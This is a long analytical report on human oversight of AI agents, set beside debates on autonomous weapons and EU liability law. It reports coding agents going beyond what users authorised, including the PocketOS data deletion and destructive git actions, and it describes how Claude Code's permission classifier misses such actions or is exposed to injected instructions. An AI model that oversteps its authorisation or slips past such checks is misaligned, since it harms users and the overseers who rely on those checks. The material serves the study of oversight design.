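Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results as it made auto mode the default on several paid plans, so it had an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. The difference is too large to dismiss easily, but the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers were handling someone else's code and had nothing to lose.

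The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, which is low enough to be practical. In the same evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate in independent tests on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

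Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

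### What a second check adds

If the classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands and a person stops 13.6%, it might seem that using both would be much safer. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that a person is just as likely to catch a command the classifier misses as any other. The share that at least one of them stops is then

1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.89) ≈ 0.905

or about 90.5%. This barely improves on 89% because the classifier leaves only 11% of the commands for the person to catch, and the person catches about one in seven of those. Even at the 17% that people managed early in a session, the total would be only about 90.9%.

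The real gain was even smaller, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. In the loss model from the start, *h* would therefore be about 5% rather than 13.6%. To stop 95% of the commands, people would have to catch more than half of those the classifier misses.

The extra protection also requires a lot of reading. In a hypothetical case where one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to review about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the classifier would have let through. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer, by contrast, raises the total from 13.6% to 89.6%.

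One response is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and compares a system that sends five requests a day with one that sends 500. Its results come from modelling, not tests on people, but the decline that Anthropic measured during long sessions supports the idea of a limited budget. Running the agent in a sandbox is one way to reduce requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

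Better prompts can help as well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

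With an ordinary prompt, reviewers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When the prompt showed the user's original restriction and the consequence of the pending action, they approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain log of the same facts lowered the rate to 32.5%. The further gain from organising those facts was too uncertain to rely on.

These reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers even with the ordinary prompt, probably because they had little else to do and half the requests were unsafe. The more informative prompt also raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. At 100 prompts a day, that would mean almost an hour of reading, so it makes sense only for a few important decisions.

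### Where developers still catch mistakes

Software developers do much of their checking before an agent starts and after it finishes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some listed actions the agent must never take. They drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, but most reviewed the results.

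Human review can catch mistakes that safety classifiers aren't designed to detect. One developer described asking for a program that goes from X to Y and stops at T on the way. An agent might write the stop at T directly into the code, whereas a good programmer would make the length of the stop adjustable. The agent's version isn't dangerous, so there is no safety reason to block it, but it isn't what the developer needed. People also know things that may not be written down, such as their company's coding practices or how an old part of the system behaves.

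Reviewing a plan suits people better than reviewing commands because they can read one plan instead of dozens of prompts and compare it with what they had in mind. This may be why Claude Code's users reject so many plans. The agent can still depart from the plan, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated a good plan as proof that the agent had followed it.

Developers took other shortcuts too. They accepted passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others were much stricter. One approved every line of serious work because colleagues would expect an explanation of exactly how it worked.

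The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Now that agents can work for hours, there is more to review at the end and more time for an undetected mistake to cause harm. The interviews also covered only a small group of experienced developers, so they are better evidence of what careful review can add than of how often people review carefully.

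The broader survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that many people review permission requests with uneven care. About 48% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, and 34% admitted they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, people may do better on a few serious decisions than Anthropic's 13.6% implies, although they tend to overstate their own care.

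### Rules that tell the checker what is allowed

Advance rules worked badly in Yan's experiment because most did not settle the decision. Yang and colleagues tested rules that did. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files from an experiment without specifying whose files it may delete. An automatic checker can detect that the agent is about to delete a colleague's files but has no rule against this.

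Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a short statement of scope to each request, such as one limiting the agent to the user's own files. With these statements, the checkers in three coding tools missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statements included, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs.

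Those results are close to a best case because the statements came from the answer key, and real users will forget things. Even so, writing one clear sentence about which files an agent may delete is much easier than noticing a wrong file in the fiftieth approval prompt.

### Does a second model count as a constraint?

Auto mode's classifier is a preventive constraint in that it runs before the agent acts and the agent can't overrule it. But because it depends on a model's judgment, it is much weaker than removing a capability, such as the PocketOS token's power to delete data.

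Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Yang and colleagues found that the checker in OpenAI's Codex sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised, because the likely damage seemed limited.

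Standing rules can have the same weakness if a model has to interpret them. In Yan's experiment, the researcher had assigned every action to a category by hand. In a separate simulation, a language model sorted software tools into the categories, and a "Never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

A second model is nevertheless safer than relying on the agent to refuse. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence what it approves. It also hides the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But the classifier sometimes needs those results. For example, a command to cancel a job may identify it only by number, while an earlier result shows whose job it is. In one test by Yang and colleagues, checkers given the rules but not these results missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared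 with 4% when they were given both.

Auto mode is closer to a soft limit for the user. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can still switch modes or run the command themselves. This design is reasonable when the main worry is the agent's judgment, though it offers little protection against a user in a hurry.

### Who answers for a miss

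Manual approval leaves a record of the user clicking "Allow", which makes the user easy to blame. In Yan's experiment, 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules had a person's explicit approval. But 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A company that relies on users' approval should expect a mistake this common, and a user blamed for it begins to resemble Elish's moral crumple zone.

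In auto mode, nobody approves individual actions. Anthropic built the classifier, made it the default, measures its errors and can improve it, so it should have to explain an ordinary miss. The user is responsible for the instructions and the agent's access. An employer can share that responsibility if it sets the mode for its staff, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

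The division is less clear for the most serious actions. Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible if such changes are rare and the user is expecting them. But this returns the most dangerous decisions to people, and people in Anthropic's own experiment approved a dangerous command 86% of the time.

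## Limits set in advance as human control: weapons and delegated AI agents

People who review an AI agent's actions one at a time approve many bad ones. They could instead make the important decisions before the agent starts and then leave it alone. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether someone who does this with a weapon still controls it, and who is to blame if it kills the wrong people. Some philosophers now apply a similar idea to AI agents that do office work.

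### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the problem to weapons in 2007. Put together, their arguments run roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known what might happen.
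2. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. If it is complex enough, nobody can reliably predict what it will attack, even when it is working properly.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the programmers for an attack they could not foresee, especially if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits.
4. It is also unfair to blame the commander, who launched the weapon but did not choose the target.
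5. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
6. So when such a weapon unlawfully kills civilians, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe how the responsibility gap could appear in a war crimes trial, where prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge. The commander could say that the weapon made a bizarre, unexpected error. The engineers could say that they had only a small part in the decision and could not test for every battlefield. All of this might be true. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject having the state pay for the damage instead, because compensation does not condemn a crime the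 way punishing a person does.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where an attack is sure to be permissible. A commander who uses it anywhere else is responsible for the results. On this view, unpredictability is often a reason to blame the commander, since launching a weapon with unpredictable effects near civilians is reckless.

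This still leaves a gap in responsibility when the commander had good reason to expect a safe attack. But rifles and bombs sometimes malfunction too, and people usually call the result an accident. The gap matters most if autonomous weapons make such accidents common, or if careless commanders can easily blame the weapons' complexity.

### What makes control meaningful

In 2013, Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because it was vague enough to suit them all. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

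Having a person present does not ensure human control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions instead.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant facts or human reasons changed. For example, a program that seemed to distinguish photos of wolves from photos of huskies failed to track the difference between the animals. Most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the program had learned to look for snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognises tanks by something that tends to accompany them would fail in the same way. A weapon that recognises tanks perfectly would also fail if it continued an attack when children appeared beside a tank and its commander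 would have called the attack off.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or used the system can understand what it does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

This second condition is hard for commanders to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would need to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this just because official procedures require them to.

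An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and is then clearly to blame.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Many critics of autonomous weapons want a person to approve each attack, or at least be able to veto it. The US Army's Patriot air defence system had people in this role. Its radar and computers detect and classify incoming aircraft and missiles, but a person has to help clear each target, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not count it as fully autonomous.

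On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's equipment had also received no reply to its electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

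The crew had the power and the time to refuse, but almost no independent evidence that the computer was wrong. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the target had been a missile, and a veto gives little protection when refusing looks more dangerous than approving.

Some of the most useful corrections could have come long before the crew saw anything on their screens, when people set the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could match them. Narrower criteria might have prevented the false alarm, at the risk of missing an unusual missile.

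The Patriots also did much of what the army wanted. A US Defense Science Board task force reported that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly hit them all. They shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. But those two friendly aircraft made up nearly a fifth of the Patriots' eleven targets.

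Amoroso and Tamburrini expect vetoes to become less useful as weapons get faster. They would still accept a veto for systems that shoot down incoming shells and missiles, provided the systems don't select people as targets. That condition can be hard to meet. Patriot's computer, for example, misidentified an aircraft carrying two people as a missile.

### Control that ends at launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that a person can control a weapon even if nobody can guide it or call it back after launch. What matters is who sets the rules that the weapon follows. Those rules can be very restrictive:

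| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment | A weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a large building |
| Range | A weapon that can travel five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away |
| Time | The weapon switches itself off an hour after launch |
| Place and time of day | The commander avoids farmland, or attacks at night when farmers are unlikely to be out |
| Type of target | The weapon attacks only if its radar, sound and ground vibration readings all match a tank |
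| Exclusions | The weapon does not attack anything with certain markings |

Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from construction sites. If the commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in an area and launches the weapon there, each attack carries out that decision. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

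The weapon may still hit a bulldozer by mistake. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building. The soldier cannot control where every fragment goes or be certain that no civilians are inside, but does control the grenade. Armies have long used anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, which nobody can redirect either.

Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets for a person to approve. People tend to trust such recommendations, so they may defer to the software while still appearing to make the decision. The Patriot crew, for example, relied on the computer's classification. A strike that a person approves could therefore be under less human control than one by an autonomous weapon with tight limits.

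The argument holds only if the commander understands the weapon and acts in good faith, and Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Wood doesn't claim that armies should use every weapon they can control in this way.

A rough formula shows what limits on area and time achieve. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon could mistake for tanks appear at a rate of *λ* per square kilometre per hour. The weapon searches *A* square kilometres for *t* hours and attacks a share *m* of the vehicles it could mistake. The expected number of wrong attacks is then about

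*λ* × *A* × *t* × *m*

as long as the weapon has enough ammunition. In an invented example, *λ* is 0.01, *A* is 10 and *m* is 0.5. A one-hour search leads to 0.05 wrong attacks on average, or about one for every 20 launches. A nine-hour search leads to 0.45. The commander can set *A* and *t* exactly but has to estimate *λ*, and can do nothing after launch if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

### When the battlefield changes

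Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars and attacking them without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini use it to show how quickly limits set in advance can go out of date. Suppose a commander launches one over an area where the only radars are far from any civilians. A few hours later, the enemy drives a mobile radar up to a school. The radar is the right kind of target, in the right area and within the time limit, so the weapon attacks it.

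By the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if giving some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving the order would prevent it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the commander must therefore be confident that the battlefield still resembles the one in the plan. The commander should become less confident of this as the hours pass.

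The Harpy fails the tracking condition here because its commander now has a strong reason not to attack and the weapon cannot respond to that reason. Wood thinks this condition is too strict. For example, the owner of an office might be able to adjust a smart thermostat only in the early morning. If a colleague who becomes ill in the cold visits that afternoon, the thermostat cools the room anyway. Wood would say that the owner controlled the thermostat but failed to plan for the visit.

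Wood's answer about responsibility is convincing. Enemies often move their radars, so a commander who chooses a nine-hour search accepts that risk, even without knowing about this school. If something unforeseeable had happened, the commander might have a good excuse, and there would again be a responsibility gap. But holding the commander responsible does not protect the children in the school, who need someone to be able to stop the attack.

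The length of the flight therefore matters. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the situation to change. Wood agrees that longer delays and distances call for more precautions. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and want close human control over the choice of targets by default, with exceptions that countries agree on for particular weapons and uses. But a weapon that needs a radio link to its operator may be useless when the enemy jams the signal.

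### An assistant with an agenda

Unlike the Harpy, an AI agent can usually stop halfway through a task and ask. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to combine advance limits with human intervention. Its example is an assistant that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. The assistant sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If the leader had to approve every item, the assistant would save her little work.

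Reviewing decisions one at a time would also miss some of the worst mistakes. The assistant might decline meetings because the slot is taken or the subject seems minor, and each refusal is reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week it may have turned away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. It might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen colleagues, each with a good reason to ask for it, and so spread confidential work widely.

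Baum and colleagues propose that she write an agenda in advance. It has four kinds of content, which for this assistant might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Handle routine mail and keep the calendar in order |
| Boundaries | Never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than talking to the press |
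| Escalation conditions | Ask her if a request is unlike any earlier one, or if students are getting fewer meetings than usual |

The considerations help when no exact rule applies, and many have exceptions. For example, the assistant may normally decline unexpected press requests, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. The escalation conditions work like approval prompts, except that she has decided beforehand when they should appear.

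She later checks the record for patterns that no single message would reveal. She may find that she cares about something she never wrote down, such as giving students priority. She then revises the agenda, and the process repeats.

To make the agent follow the agenda, Baum and colleagues rely on training, checks inside the agent's software, and outside limits such as restricted permissions. Persuading people to write a useful agenda may be harder. In Yan's experiment, most people who could set firm rules chose "Ask me first" instead. The group leader may do better because her job already supplies many rules, such as her university's confidentiality policy. However, Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and have not tested the method on real users.

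### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the assistant leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, even though the agenda was sensible and the group leader inspected the records carefully. Blaming the group leader would be unfair, but Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes an explanation to the collaborator whose work leaked. They call this *strict moral answerability*.

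She can justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right and nothing wrong was done under it, or she can admit that the agenda had a gap but explain why she could not reasonably have known about it. Blame is appropriate only if she has no good answer.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Although the group leader could not have stopped this particular leak, she could have taken precautions earlier against leaks in general. The same reply works for a commander who chose a weapon's area and time limits.

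This closes only part of the responsibility gap, because it ensures that someone owes an explanation but not that anyone is fairly to blame or has to pay compensation. Sparrow and the critics who worry about war crimes trials wanted more than an explanation.

When something does go wrong, Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What it could look like | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
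| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention students | The group leader |
| Translation | The software cannot represent a rule with exceptions, or a revision never reaches the agent | The provider of the software |
| Compliance | The agent forwards a manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | The group leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

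More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's. In the PocketOS deletion, the customer, the toolmaker and the host all had something to explain. The case also shows how each party may use its explanation to blame the others.

### Luck and empty paperwork

Baum and colleagues consider the objection that their approach makes responsibility depend on luck. Two group leaders could write the same agenda with equal care, and only one might encounter a case it doesn't cover. They reply that luck does not decide whether a leader is answerable, and that an unlucky leader can excuse herself by showing she could not have anticipated the problem. This protects her from unfair blame if people listen. But people are likely to question only the unlucky leader, and they will already know what went wrong, which may seem obvious to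 them in hindsight.

Another objection is that an agenda and regular inspections could create an illusion of control. An organisation might file the right documents without anyone reading them. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach can't prevent this, but think it makes the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons for its rules, and a real inspection covers how the agent behaved over time. The leader also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

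An organisation could test whether its inspections are only paperwork by checking whether they ever change the agenda. If months of records never lead to a revision, either the agenda was very good or nobody is reading the records. Baum and colleagues also say that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can oversee it properly. This rule is strict, and companies that expect an agent to save them money will be tempted to ignore it.

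### Should a machine refuse an order?

An agent with an agenda will sometimes get an order that conflicts with it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that machines should sometimes refuse, that they should give reasons, and that the user should often be able to override them. In one of their examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross the road. The light is green, but the robot refuses because a car is about to run the red light on the other side.

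Overrides are useful because machines can be wrong too. A surgical robot might refuse a risky approach that the surgeon considers necessary. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest these rules:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
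| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would interfere with more important work | In an emergency |

A user can override a refusal only if they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine objects on legal or ethical grounds, the user must first discuss the objection with it. For example, a passenger trying to reach a hospital could insist that a self-driving taxi make an illegal U-turn.

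Slavkovik and colleagues' table allows users to accept risks to themselves, but they say elsewhere that the blind person should not be able to override the guide dog. A better rule might let users accept a risk only when they understand the danger, which someone who can't see the car may not.

Another of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The table treats this as an ethical objection, so the user could override it. But the victims have not agreed to the risk, which is the same reason Slavkovik and colleagues give for not letting users endanger nearby workers. Accepting liability also does little for the victims if nobody can find the sender. It would make more sense to block overrides whenever the order would seriously harm someone else, physically or financially.

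### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over a different kind of limit: restrictions that Anthropic had written into a contract. A contract term lets a supplier tell a military customer what it may not do, but unlike a refusal by the model, it does not stop an order from going through.

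Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

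The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. The department has said that it does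 not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the disagreement was mostly about who has final authority.

Anthropic maintains that the government must accept the two restrictions if it wants to use Claude. In court, it has also argued that the government cannot punish it for refusing to drop them. The company has warned that other American businesses could face similar punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

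Both sides have a reasonable case. Unlike a company's executives, elected leaders answer to voters for how the military behaves, and a commander cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of an operation. But the maker of a model may know more than its customers about when it fails. "Any lawful use" also provides only as much protection as the law does, and countries have not yet agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. The tracking condition doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should follow.

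The two sides could also have ended the contract. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the California judge noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. The legal question was whether the government could go further.

The courts have ruled differently, partly because the government made two designations, which rest on separate laws according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The California court temporarily blocked one in March and set it aside on August 27, calling the government's evidence "slim". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk.

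On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Unless the court reverses the ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

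## How law divides responsibility between maker, operator and supervisor

Anthropic tried to restrict the use of its model through a contract, which binds only the parties that sign it. A legislature can bind everyone who makes, sells or runs an autonomous system. It can require safeguards before anyone is hurt, or make someone pay for the harm afterwards.

### Rules before harm or liability after it

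The economist Steven Shavell compared these two methods in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under a safety rule, a regulator decides which precautions a company must take. Under liability, the company decides for itself, knowing that it may have to pay if someone gets hurt. Shavell argued that four considerations determine which method works better:

| Consideration | Which method it favours |
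|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and the cost of avoiding it | Liability, if the company knows more than the regulator |
| Whether the company could pay for all the harm | Rules, if a serious accident would cost more than the company has |
| Whether victims would sue | Rules, if the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
| The cost of running the system | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors have to check everyone |

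The second and third considerations weaken a company's reason to take care. Its expected saving from a precaution is

Δ*p* × *s* × min(*L*, *W*)

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *s* is the chance that the victims sue and win, *L* is the harm, and *W* is the most the company can pay.

Suppose a built-in limit reduces the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point, so it is worth $100,000 a year to society. If the company can pay only $4 million and victims would win half their lawsuits, the limit saves the company just $20,000 a year, so it would refuse to spend $30,000 a year on it. A rule requiring the limit would solve this, provided the regulator knows the cost. If the limit costs $150,000 a year, perhaps because it blocks many good actions, the rule wastes $50,000 a year.

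Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines rules with liability. Rules set a minimum that regulators can check, and liability encourages precautions that regulators don't know about. For the same reason, he thought a company should not automatically escape liability because it had followed the rules.

AI developers usually understand their systems better than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. But a small developer may be unable to pay for a large accident, and victims may never learn that software contributed to their loss.

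### Legal methods and kinds of safeguard

The choice between rules and liability is separate from the choice between built-in limits and human intervention. Each legal method can promote either kind of safeguard:

| | Built-in limits | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in advance | US brokers must have controls that stop oversized orders | EU law will require companies to have people oversee high-risk AI systems |
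| Liability afterwards | The verdict against Tesla gives carmakers a reason to restrict where their systems work | The same jury put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver, which gives drivers a reason to watch the road |

Regulators can also punish a company for breaking a rule, as they did with Citigroup and Knight. But where the law relies on liability alone, a company can choose its own safeguard, and it may prefer a human supervisor to a hard limit, especially if it expects a court to blame the supervisor.

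### Design first under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly sets rules in advance. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control traffic lights. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally.

Providers have to follow an order of preference much like the one in the US military's safety standard. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires them to:

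1. eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible;
2. add controls, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate;
3. give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The remaining risk must be acceptable, although the article doesn't specify who decides this. Read strictly, the order prevents a provider from choosing a warning over a feasible hard limit because the warning is cheaper. But the first step allows a provider to reduce a risk without eliminating it, so a provider could argue that a weaker design change is enough. The article also covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably address.

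Human oversight is mainly a backup in this scheme. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, it aims particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The people who oversee a system must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits and watch for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
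- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state.

The Act does not define a safe state, which is a significant omission for any system that cannot simply stand still.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt. The second person doesn't help if both people defer to the software in the same way.

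### What deployers must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

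These duties fall on the organisation, not on the employee who monitors the system. However, Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions that guide the monitoring, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover risks. The deployer also has a financial reason not to look closely for risks, because if it suspects one, it must stop using a system it has paid for.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

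The Act also applies only indirectly to some of the machines in this history. Lawmakers writing the EU's rules for cars must take the high-risk requirements "into account", according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, but carmakers don't have to follow those requirements directly. The 2026 amendments moved industrial machinery into the same group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must put equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

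The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the maker of the model, the provider of the agent and the deployer each have separate duties. Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its use. A recruitment agent is high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent generally isn't, so Articles 9 and 14 probably wouldn't have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's data even if they had been in force. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

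### Software becomes a product

An injured person needs a law other than the AI Act to get compensation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves other EU rules on product safety and consumer protection in place. One of the most important is the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. EU countries must write it into national law by that date, and the old rules continue to cover earlier products.

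| | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|
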